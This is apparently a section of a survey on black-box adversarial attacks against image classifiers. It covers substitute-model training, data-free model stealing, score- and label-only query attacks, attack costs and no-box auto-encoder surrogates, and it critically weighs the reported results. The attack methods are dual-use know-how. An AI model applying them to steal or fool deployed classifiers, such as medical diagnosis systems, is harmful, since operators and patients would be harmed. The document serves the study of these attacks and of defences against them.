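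Kariyappa and colleagues also tested Jacobian-based augmentation on harder tasks, with 100 seeds and six rounds. The substitutes reached 62.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 25.1% on CIFAR-10, 17.2% on SVHN and 12.8% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Kariyappa's group attributes the low accuracy to the new pictures being very similar to the seeds. Papernot's group had reached 71.4% on the traffic signs, but with 1,000 seeds. A hundred seeds give only about two examples for each of the 43 kinds of sign, and repeatedly doubling the set doesn't supply the missing variety.

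### Training without real images

An attacker with no seeds at all can let a second network, the generator, invent the queries. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, the target $T$ labels it, and the substitute $S$ learns to give the same answer. The generator meanwhile learns to produce images on which the two models disagree, since images on which they already agree teach the substitute little. With $d$ as some measure of the difference between two answers, the whole procedure is a game:

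$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\, d\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big) \big].$$

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was the first adversarial attack built this way. A generator without real pictures to imitate tends to produce images from only a few classes, so DaST gives its generator a separate branch for each class. The generator's loss also includes a term that penalises images the substitute does not assign to the intended class. DaST can learn from either the target's probabilities or its labels.

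MAZE drops the branches and pursues disagreement more directly. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes as each pixel changes, and that depends on the target's gradient. Kariyappa's group estimate it from pairs of queries. They shift the image by a tiny step $h$ in a random direction $u$ (of length 1), see how much the disagreement $L$ changes, and compute

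$$\hat g = n \, \frac{L(x + h u) - L(x)}{h} \, u ,$$

where $n$ is the number of input values. One such estimate is very noisy, so they average ten. The attacker holds the generator and can carry the estimate back through it exactly. The price is that each round uses 11 queries per image on the generator and only 5 on the substitute. Over two thirds of the 30 million queries therefore go into estimating gradients.

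Truong's group found that one random direction per estimate is enough, because many crude updates work as well as a few accurate ones. The estimates must still point broadly the right way. When the group randomly reversed half of them, the substitute never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Truong and colleagues also changed the measure of disagreement between the two models. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its gradient fades as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator with almost no guidance. They instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. This raised the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

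The target returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant, which is the same for every class. In the networks the group checked, the logits average almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant and leaves the logits. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and subtracting their mean, −2.14, restores the logits.

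| | DaST | MAZE | Data-free model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator maximises | Disagreement, plus a spread over all classes | Disagreement between probabilities | Disagreement between logits |
| Feedback needed | Probabilities or labels | Probabilities | Probabilities |
| Queries | 2 million (probabilities) or 20 million (labels), for digits | 30 million | 2 million for SVHN, 20 million for CIFAR-10 |
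| Substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 25.2% (probabilities), 20.4% (labels) | 89.9%; target 92.3% | 88.1%; target 95.5% |
| Untargeted attack success on CIFAR-10 | 59.7% (probabilities), 28.4% (labels) | Not reported | Not reported |

At ten queries a second, 20 million queries take 23 days. An operator might well notice them or charge for them. MAZE and data-free model extraction come from research on model stealing. The aim there is to produce a working copy of the target, so neither paper measures how well attacks computed on the copy transfer to the target.

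### How far to trust these results

DaST's most striking result is against a digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues set up on Microsoft's Azure service from a tutorial. With 20 million label-only queries, their substitute produced untargeted attacks that succeeded on 98.35% of the digits the target had classified correctly. A surrogate trained on the same data as the target reached 66.25% with the same iterated sign attack. But the target was a weak model, with 91.93% accuracy on a task where over 99% is routine. Training on labels also worked better than training on probabilities here, the reverse of the group's other digit test. They attribute this to overfitting.

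The number of queries is also hard to justify. In the group's own comparison, a query attack that works on one image at a time always succeeded and needed about 670 queries per digit for a perturbation of the same size. Twenty million queries would be enough for roughly 30,000 such attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the results depend heavily on the substitute's architecture and the attack used. When the target returned probabilities, a ResNet-50 substitute reached a 59.7% success rate, about the same as the 59.2% for a same-data surrogate, though its perturbations were 17% longer on average. A VGG-13 substitute reached 93.1% with the iterated attack and 6.9% with the one-step attack. The target was a VGG-16, which is closely related to VGG-13, and an attacker would not normally know that. The paper also gives two different success rates, 20.45% and 23.93%, for what should be the same targeted attack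 on digits.

Mingyi Zhou, DaST's first author, writes in the notes to the published code that results differ between machines even with every random seed fixed, and that training on CIFAR-10 is unstable for reasons Zhou does not know. One logged run collapsed, while another reached a success rate of 80%. The main comparisons in the MAZE and data-free extraction papers leave out DaST, so they don't independently check its results. It seems best to treat DaST's CIFAR-10 figures as what the method can do in a good run.

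MAZE has a similar problem. When Truong's group rebuilt it from the published description, their best copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 45.6% accurate, about half of what Kariyappa's group had reported. The targets were not identical, and Kariyappa's group had declined to share their code, so the rebuilt version may have missed something. Truong's group also concede that their own query counts leave out tuning. The method's accuracy can be sensitive to tuning, and a real attacker would need extra queries to do it.

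Later methods are designed to remove some of these drawbacks. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *DST*, train the substitute to match each of the target's outputs and also the relations among several outputs. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes DFMS-HL as the best method of its time and the one that extended the problem to label-only feedback. It also notes that DFMS-HL is not strictly data-free, because it starts from artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

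### Why a good copy may still transfer badly

A substitute can give the same answers as the target on every natural image and still be useless for an attack. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in natural images. The target returns class A when the first pixel is above 0.5, and the substitute returns A when the second one is, so the two models agree on every natural image. If an image has both pixels at 0.55 and the attacker has a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers only the second pixel, to 0.45, because the substitute's answer doesn't depend on the first. The substitute switches to class B, but the target still returns A.

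The labels of natural images may not determine the gradients that transfer depends on, but unnatural queries can. For example, if the target answers A for an image with pixels at 0.55 and 0.45, the attacker learns that the substitute relies on the wrong pixel. The attacker therefore has good reason to query with altered or invented images even when real ones are available.

The example also shows a weakness in the augmentation formula. As Papernot's group write it, the step makes the substitute more confident in the label it already has. From 0.55 and 0.55 it leads to 0.55 and 0.65, where both models return A and the attacker learns nothing. A step in the opposite direction would expose the mistake. The group found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds raised agreement with a neural-network target from 78% to 89% after nine rounds. They explain the improvement differently,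 saying that steps in a single direction soon reach the limits of the valid pixel range.

Their measurements confirm that a substitute's accuracy does not reliably predict how often its attacks transfer. Two substitutes of different designs had almost the same accuracy on digits, 71.3% and 70.8%, but their attacks transferred at rates of 43.5% and 54.5%. For traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. DaST is a more extreme case, if its figures hold, because its substitute classified only a quarter of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The high accuracies of MAZE and data-free model extraction are encouraging for an attacker but do not establish how many attacks would succeed.

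Success on the substitute is also a poor guide to success on the target. Papernot and colleagues hardened a digit classifier by training it on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3, then trained a substitute on its labels. At the same budget, the one-step attack succeeded on 93.6% of digits against the substitute and 1.3% against the target, so the substitute had not acquired the target's resistance. The same attack with white-box access to the target succeeded on only 0.9%, so poor alignment between the two models was not the main cause of the failure.

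### More classes, larger pictures, fewer answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels in 10 to 43 classes. Starting with ten seeds for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and doubling the set six times would take 640,000 queries. DaST would need a generator with 1,000 branches.

Resolution matters most for methods that estimate gradients. A random direction in a space of $n$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the true gradient. This is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and 0.0026 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker would need 49 times as many directions to get an equally good estimate for the larger picture. Kariyappa's group also found, on a smaller scale, that the number of queries grew with input size and task difficulty.

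This kind of estimate fails with label-only feedback, because a tiny step almost never changes the winning label and the measured difference is nearly always zero. Jacobian-based augmentation and DaST avoid the problem by taking their gradients from the substitute, although DaST's success on CIFAR-10 fell by half when the target returned only labels. Labels also carry less information when there are few classes. A diagnosis system that answers only "disease" or "no disease" reveals at most one bit per query, compared with about ten for a label chosen from 1,000.

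### Diffusion models and medical images

Diffusion models are a newer source of query images. They generate a picture by gradually removing noise over many small steps, usually guided by a text description. Anyone can download one trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. An attacker who knows the target's class names could generate several hundred pictures of each class, have the target label them and train a substitute on the labeled pictures. This requires no gradient estimates and works even if the target returns only labels. At 500 pictures per class, copying a ten-class target would take 5,000 queries, far fewer than the millions that DaST or MAZE use.

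How well it works should depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble the target's training data. Truong's group tested this with real pictures, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier of 95.5% accuracy by querying it with other datasets. The copy was 93.5% accurate with CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same collection of web photographs. It reached at most 66.6% with photographed house numbers and 37.2% with MNIST digits.

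Diffusion-generated pictures of dogs and lorries probably belong near the top of that range. Generated pictures of a rare skin disease or a retinal scan may belong near the bottom, because a general image generator was trained on few of them. It may get the outline of a scan right but the fine texture wrong, and the diagnosis may depend on that texture. A classifier might also label nearly all such pictures healthy, and the attacker would then learn almost nothing about where the boundary lies. The target would still label every picture, so the attacker would have no warning that the queries were unsuitable.

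A few genuine images could greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 100 pictures from the target's training set and trained its generator both to imitate them and to find inputs on which the substitute and target disagreed. MAZE then reached 90% of the target's accuracy with 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million for traffic signs, and 10 million instead of 30 million for CIFAR-10. If the attacker has no genuine images, Truong and colleagues suggest training a rough substitute on whatever pictures are available and then refining it with a generator. A diffusion model could supply those pictures.

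### Contract and Conquer

All the methods so far try to copy the target on all inputs. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) copies it only around the image being attacked, and proves that the attack must succeed under certain assumptions.

The attacker draws 10,000 pictures at random from a held-out dataset, keeps the 299 closest to the picture under attack, and trains a small substitute network on the target's labels for them. A white-box attack on this substitute produces a candidate. If the candidate fails on the target, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's label, retrains the substitute, and tries again. The next candidate must stay within the original budget, and its distance from the failed candidate can be at most $r$ times the distance between the last two candidates (with $r = 0.99$).

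The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The substitute matches the target on every picture in its training set, and half the gap between its top two outputs is always more than some margin $\kappa$.
- Its outputs never change faster than a rate $\gamma$ as the pixel values change.
- The white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the substitute in every round, however small the search region has become.

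Consecutive candidates move closer together each round. Once they are less than $\kappa/\gamma$ apart, the substitute's outputs cannot change enough between them to alter the label. The new candidate has a wrong label on the substitute, by the third assumption, so the previous candidate must have the same wrong label. But the substitute agrees with the target on the previous candidate, because it was trained on it. The target therefore got that candidate wrong, and the attack had already succeeded. The number of rounds $N$ that guarantees this satisfies

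$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\gamma \varepsilon / \kappa)}{\ln(1/r)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.125$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 100$, for instance, $N$ is 481, and every round includes training a network.

The guarantee depends mostly on the third assumption. Suppose the target is robust and gives the right label everywhere within the budget. Every candidate then enters the training set with the right label, and a substitute that meets the first two assumptions eventually has no adversarial example left in the search region. This violates the third assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee success against an arbitrary target, and the attacker can find out whether it applies only by running the attack. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumptions mild and checkable in practice, though they list weakening the third as future work.

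In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker had 500 queries per picture and used 300 of them for the initial labels. That left at most 200 rounds, and the bound applies within 200 rounds only if $\gamma$ is no more than about 60 times $\kappa$. The attack succeeded on all 100 test pictures for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using about 490 queries per picture. In the label-only tests, the largest change to any value averaged 0.153 for the ResNet and 0.165 for the transformer, or roughly 40 levels. That is well above the 16 levels at which noise stays faint, and also above the 0.125 that the algorithm is supposed to allow. The best rival on this measure, a query attack called GeoDA, needed changes of 0.180 and 0.190, so the improvement is modest.

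The held-out images came from the same datasets as the target's training data, so this attacker has thousands of matching images and lacks only a model. Someone attacking a private classifier without such images would have to draw the 299 neighbours from elsewhere. The proof does not require the neighbours to match the training data, but the experiments do not show how many queries the attack would take if they didn't.

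## Can the attacker search with queries and use no surrogate?

In a query attack, the attacker takes every measurement from the target itself, so errors from a mismatched surrogate can't arise. But the attacker must start the search again for each new image, whereas a surrogate, once trained, can be reused for any number of images.

### What a gradient costs

Suppose the target returns a probability for every class. The attacker can then compute the loss $L(x)$ for any picture, but cannot run the backward pass that would give its gradient. The simplest way round this is to measure the gradient one value at a time. The attacker raises pixel value $i$ by a tiny amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

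$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h} ,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This takes two queries per value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient costs 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

*ZOO* (2017) made the approach workable by estimating only part of the gradient before each update. The attack uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for 128 randomly chosen values, updates those values, and repeats with another 128. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the picture, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With at most 384,000 queries per picture, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures. A targeted attack with larger patterns took about 3.9 million queries to make the network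 classify one difficult picture of a bagel as a grand piano.

The same experiments compare querying with training a substitute. On CIFAR-10, ZOO reached the chosen class in 96.8% of attempts. Attacks using a substitute with the target's network design, trained by Papernot's method starting from 150 pictures, did so in at most 11.5%. The comparison is uneven because the substitute needed roughly 4,800 queries in total, while ZOO could use 256,000 in a single run on one picture. Still, it shows that an attacker gains from measuring the target directly, especially when the goal is a particular wrong class.

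### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, shift all the pixel values at once, as MAZE later did. They query the target a small step $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along a random direction $u$, in which every entry comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and average the results over $m$ directions:

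$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)}{2\sigma} \, u_j .$$

This estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimization method. Each entry of $\hat g$ contains the true slope for that value plus noise from the other values, and the noise averages out as $m$ grows.

A linear target shows why this helps. Suppose it has 150,528 weights of similar size, and the attacker tests 1,000 random directions with 2,000 queries. The estimate then has the right sign for about 53% of the values. By the formula for sign agreement given earlier, a step along those signs has $2 \times 0.5325 - 1$, or 6.5%, of the white-box effect. If the attacker instead uses the 2,000 queries to test single values, they learn only 1,000 signs, though almost perfectly, and get 0.7% of the white-box effect. Random directions work better here because they give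 the attacker a guess for every value, even though each guess is only slightly better than chance.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per gradient estimate and took a PGD step using the estimate's sign. Against Inception v3, with a randomly chosen target class and a perturbation limit of 0.05 per value (about 13 levels), the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The median number of queries was 11,550, or 231 steps. They estimated that the attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. But they ran no direct comparison, because ZOO tries to minimise the overall length of the perturbation while NES works within a fixed limit per value.

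### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of gradients. It proposes a change, queries the target once, and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. The loss is the target's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so the attack has succeeded when the loss is below zero.

The first proposal covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide and, within each stripe, raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget $\varepsilon$. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and sets every value in it to the original plus or minus $\varepsilon$, with one sign per colour channel. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels runs from 50 pixels a side to 3.

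The shape matters because a convolutional network first applies small filters to square patches of the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the entire patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels, 36 altered pixels in a 6-by-6 square contain 16 complete patches. A 3-by-12 strip contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels will usually contain none. In tests on a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. This argument is specific to convolutional networks, and all three ImageNet targets in the main comparison were convolutional.

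With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception v3 and on practically none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries, respectively. For VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. Suya and colleagues also found that the attack's random starting pattern fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of pictures before any search. Easy pictures therefore bring the averages down considerably, and the averages are a poor guide to how many queries an attacker needs to reach a chosen class.

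Random search also works where gradients are misleading. One of Mądry's hardened MNIST networks, tested with a cap of 2.5 on the overall length of the perturbation, kept 36.0% accuracy against white-box PGD with 100 random starts but only 2.4% against Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point towards the errors, although the network is no harder to fool. An attacker who sees only scores can therefore do better than one who has the parameters and relies on a single gradient method.

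### Following the boundary with labels alone

Small changes to the original picture rarely alter the label, so label-only attacks start with a picture that the target already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues first used this reversal against a target model that returns only its top class and that class's score. The attacker starts with a picture of the chosen class, so that the model returns that class's score. The attacker then alternates between moving the picture as far towards the original as possible without changing the label and using NES to raise the chosen class's score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of pictures with a median of 49,624 queries, over four times as many as when the model returns all the scores.

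When the model returned only a label, the group made a substitute for the missing score by adding slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how many of the copies still received the chosen label. Each measurement took 50 queries instead of one, which raised the median to 2.7 million queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge developed at about the same time, uses no score at all. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the attack alternates between steps along the decision boundary, which keep the wrong label, and steps towards the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made this more efficient by estimating which way the boundary faces. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, sets out the steps:

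1. Add random noise to the original until the label changes. (For a targeted attack, one can begin with a picture of the chosen class.)
2. Find the boundary on the line between this picture and the original by binary search. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. Estimate the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.
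4. Step in that direction, deeper into the wrong class, and return to step 2.

The third step works because the picture now sits on the boundary, where about half of all tiny random steps change the label. In its simplest form the estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} s_b \, u_b ,$$

where $s_b$ is $+1$ if a small step along the random direction $u_b$ gives a wrong label and $-1$ if it gives the right one.

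A picture with two values shows why moving away from the boundary helps the attacker get closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the target misclassifies any picture whose first value exceeds 1. The attacker has found the boundary point (1, 3), which is 3.16 from the original. The estimated direction is perpendicular to the boundary, so a step of length 2 takes the attacker to (3, 3). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the original.

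On a perfectly flat boundary, an attacker who sees yes-or-no answers can estimate the direction as well as one who sees exact scores by using only about 1.6 times as many random directions. Much of the rest of the increase in queries comes from shrinking the perturbation. HopSkipJump starts far from the original and has to reduce a large perturbation to fit the budget, with a new binary search in every round, whereas NES and Square Attack start at the original and always stay within the budget. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. It can limit either the overall length of the perturbation or the largest change to any value.

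Sign Flip and RayS use random search rather than gradient estimation, and they need only the model's predicted label. Andriushchenko's group observed that when the change to each input value is capped, successful perturbations usually change every value by the full amount, up or down, so an attack mainly needs to find the right pattern of signs. Sign Flip reverses some signs at random, shrinks the perturbation, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. RayS measures how large a perturbation with a given sign pattern must be to change the label, then reverses blocks of signs to find a pattern that works with a smaller perturbation. Suya and colleagues rank random-search methods like these as the best label-only attacks under a cap per value, but say that gradient estimation is better for making the perturbation as small as possible.

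Computing time matters as well as the number of queries. Suya's group compared RayS with an attack based on Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new query using a statistical model of the answers so far. In untargeted, label-only attacks on Inception v3, the Bayesian attack succeeded more often when queries were few. But its calculations are slow, and for the same computing time RayS succeeded far more often. When all the scores were available, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method both for the same number of queries and for the same computing time.

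### Does the top score help?

Many commercial services return scores for only a few top classes. This hinders an untargeted attack little, because most methods need only the true class's score, and the true class stays at the top until the attack succeeds. It is a bigger problem for a targeted attack, because the target class is usually not among those returned for the original image.

Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a model that returned its top class with a score. They found only one published attack designed for this situation, the top-score version of NES, and built a second by adapting Square Attack to start from a picture of the chosen class. They compared both with Sign Flip, which uses only labels, under a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but Sign Flip beat the adapted Square Attack over most of the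 range.

Extra information cannot make an attacker worse off, since an attacker who has the top score can still run Sign Flip. The result therefore reflects how little work has gone into top-score attacks, and a better method may well change it. Suya's group call the experiment preliminary. For now, an operator who hides the top score but still returns the label removes information that the best known targeted attacks barely use. Hiding the rest of the scores makes a much larger difference. According to the survey, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, apparently for targeted attacks, while success with all the scores is near-perfect at the same limit.

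### Results since 2025, and whether they need a surrogate

A good surrogate still saves many queries. Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four surrogates trained on the same data as the target, tried a transfer attack first, and ran Square Attack only on the pictures where the transfer failed. This combination fooled the target every time, with an average of 117 queries. Without the surrogates, Square Attack also fooled the target every time, but it needed an average of 2,317 queries, about 20 times as many.

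Many recent query attacks use a surrogate, so their results may not apply to an attacker who has none. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested one such attack, SQBA, on an ImageNet ResNet-50. It succeeded on 99.6% of images when the surrogate was the target itself, but on only 21.6% when the surrogate was a ConvNeXt, a network of a different design. This suggests that a public model built for another task may be a poor guide for queries.

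GreedyPixel also uses a surrogate, but only to decide which pixels to try first. For each pixel, it queries the target with all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour values by the full budget. It keeps the best of the eight if the target's loss falls, and otherwise leaves the pixel alone. The attack stops as soon as the target misclassifies the picture. One pass takes at most 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 401,408 for a 224-by-224 picture.

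Wang and colleagues also ran GreedyPixel with the pixels in random order, which removes the surrogate. With perturbations limited to 4/255 and a maximum of 20,000 queries, success on the ResNet-50 fell only from 60.0% to 54.9%. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at 100%, and the average number of queries rose from 1,997 to 2,220. So the attack does not really need its surrogate. Three transfer-only attacks, which make no queries, succeeded between 8.0% and 19.5% of the time on the same ResNet-50 under the same perturbation limit.

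None of the attacks below uses a surrogate. Results from before 2025 are marked as history.

| Attack | Date | Feedback | Dataset and goal | ε | Queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2017, history | All scores | ImageNet, untargeted | No fixed budget | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | 2018, history | All scores | ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
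| NES | 2018, history | Top score | ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES with noisy copies | 2018, history | Label only | ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Square Attack on Inception v3 | 2019, history | All scores | ImageNet, untargeted | 0.05 | 197 (mean) | 99.7% |
| Best label-only attack in Suya and colleagues | 2023, history | Label only | ImageNet, apparently targeted | Not stated | Limit of 10,000 | 20% |
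| GreedyPixel, random order | 2025 | All scores | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.016 | 2,220 (mean) | 100% |
| GreedyPixel, random order, on ResNet-50 | 2025 | All scores | ImageNet, untargeted | 0.016 | 14,149 (mean), limit of 20,000 | 54.9% |

The table does not show that GreedyPixel is worse than Square Attack. GreedyPixel had less than a third of the query budget, and its averages appear to include failed attempts, each counted as the full 20,000 queries, while Andriushchenko's group averaged only over successes. When Wang's group raised the limit to 100,000 queries, GreedyPixel's success rate on the ResNet-50 with the surrogate's ordering reached 98.1%. The evidence also does not support their claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack to date, because they did not run Square Attack at the same budget.

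Removing the budget greatly reduces the number of queries the attack needs. If GreedyPixel may change each pixel by any amount, it needs an average of 980 queries on the ResNet-50 and succeeds on 99.9% of pictures, although this version does use the surrogate's ordering. But the changes are easier to see. In a study, 30 participants judged 20 of 50 such ImageNet pictures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 49 of 50 at the budget of 4/255.

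### What a private system may withhold

All these attacks assume that the attacker can query the target many times. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial service that charged about $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018. At that price, their attack costs about $28 per picture with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the label. At ten queries a second, the version with scores takes 19 minutes and the label-only version takes three days. Query limits and detectors that flag long runs of similar pictures can stop the attack well before it finishes. An attacker can spread the cost over many pictures by searching for one universal perturbation that works on them, as researchers have done by querying medical classifiers.

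Cost and detection matter less when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor. The enclave hides the model's parameters from the machine's owner, who can still query the model. An attacker who owns the machine may be able to send millions of pictures unobserved.

The attacker must also control the exact pixel values that reach the model. The step $\sigma$ in the NES experiments is 0.001, a quarter of one level in an ordinary image file. If the system rounds its input to whole levels, about 95% of the values in a query do not change. ZOO's step is ten times smaller, so rounding would erase it completely. Larger steps avoid the problem but make the estimate less accurate. Square Attack and GreedyPixel change values by several whole levels, so their changes survive rounding, but resizing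 or compression can still blur a square three pixels wide or a single altered pixel. An attacker cannot submit exact values to a system that takes its pictures straight from a camera or scanner.

Public services can return enough information for an attack to work. Ilyas's group used the top-score method to make Google's image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as a "dog", with a budget of 0.1. Wang and colleagues lowered the score of the correct class on Google's and Amazon's services with at most 400 queries per picture. Both demonstrations used selected pictures and reported no success rate, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

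Precise and stable answers are just as important. If a small step lowers a probability from 0.9312 to 0.9308, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.93 both times, and the attacker measures a slope of zero. If the system adds randomness to its input or its scores, a random-search attack may keep a change that did nothing. In a binary search, one wrong early answer puts every later query in the wrong part of the search range. The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

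## What can be done with no queries and almost no data?

Training a substitute and searching with queries both depend on the target's outputs, which outsiders cannot always see. If a hospital runs its classifier only on its own network, an attacker may be able to get one finished image into the system without seeing the result. An attacker who also has few suitable images must either train a surrogate on those few or attack without one.

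### Why an ordinary classifier fails with 20 pictures

Suppose the attacker has ten pictures from each of two classes and trains a classifier on them in the usual way. A linear classifier for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, and 20 labelled pictures place only 20 conditions on them. Countless sets of weights label all 20 pictures correctly, and in most of these sets the signs match the target's little more often than chance. Neural networks have even more parameters, so they can memorise the 20 pictures, an extreme case of overfitting.

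In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained standard networks on 20 pictures from two ImageNet classes. On new pictures from the same classes, the VGG networks averaged 68.49% accuracy and the ResNets 63.65%, where guessing gives 50%. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as training on altered copies of the pictures, helped only a little. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, attacks computed on these two-class networks lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks only from 87.55% to 81.29%.

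### Prototype auto-encoders

Li's group replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, in which an encoder $E$ turns a picture into a list of features and a decoder $D$ turns the features back into a picture. An ordinary auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input by minimising $\lVert D(E(x)) - x \rVert^2$. It overfits less than a classifier, perhaps because it has to predict thousands of pixel values for each picture instead of a single label. But it can reproduce its input perfectly without learning any difference between the classes.

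The researchers therefore made the task harder. In one version the auto-encoder must turn a rotated picture upright, and in another it must reassemble a picture cut into four shuffled tiles. Neither version uses labels, but the auto-encoder does better at both if it learns something about what the picture contains.

The most effective version does use the labels. The attacker picks one picture at random from each class as its prototype, $x^{(0)}$ for class 0 and $x^{(1)}$ for class 1, and trains the auto-encoder to turn every picture into the prototype of its class:

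$$L_{\text{prototype}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert D(E(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training pictures and $y_i$ is the class of picture $x_i$. If the classes are dogs and lorries, the model should turn every dog picture into the same dog picture and every lorry picture into the same lorry picture, which is possible only if its features distinguish the two classes. A stronger variant attaches 20 decoders to one encoder and gives each decoder its own pair of prototypes.

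An auto-encoder has no class probabilities to attack, so Li and colleagues built some from distances. They compare the output for picture $x$ with the prototype $\tilde x_y$ of its own class and with prototypes of the other class:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(-\lambda \lVert D(E(x)) - \tilde x_y \rVert^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\lambda \lVert D(E(x)) - \tilde x_j \rVert^2\big)} .$$

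The sum runs over the prototypes of both classes, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments. The attacker changes $x$ to raise this loss, which moves the output away from the right prototype and towards a wrong one. For example, suppose each class has one prototype, and the output's squared distance is 1 to the right prototype and 3 to the wrong one. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If a perturbation changes the distances to 2.5 and 1.5, the fraction drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

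After 200 steps of the iterated sign method on this loss, the attacker has a first adversarial picture $x'$. The attacker then runs another 100 steps that ignore the decoder and look for a picture $x''$ within the budget that maximises

$$\big\langle E(x'') - E(x),\; E(x') - E(x) \big\rangle .$$

This product is large when the features move far from their original values in the direction in which $x'$ shifted them. The second stage presumably helps because the decoder has only memorised prototypes, while the encoder has learned features that other networks may share.

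The first stage matters less than its formula suggests. When Li's group skipped it and used an unaltered picture of the other class to set the direction, the targets' average accuracy was 32.47%, versus 31.26% for the full method. Most of the gain over an ordinary small classifier must therefore come from how the surrogate learns and from attacking its features.

### Results on ImageNet and on faces

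For the ImageNet test, Li and colleagues altered 5,000 pictures from 500 classes. They trained each surrogate on 20 pictures from two classes, including the picture under attack. For comparison, they used a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million pictures as the targets. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight targets after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
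|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, 20 pictures | 57.78% | 65.13% |
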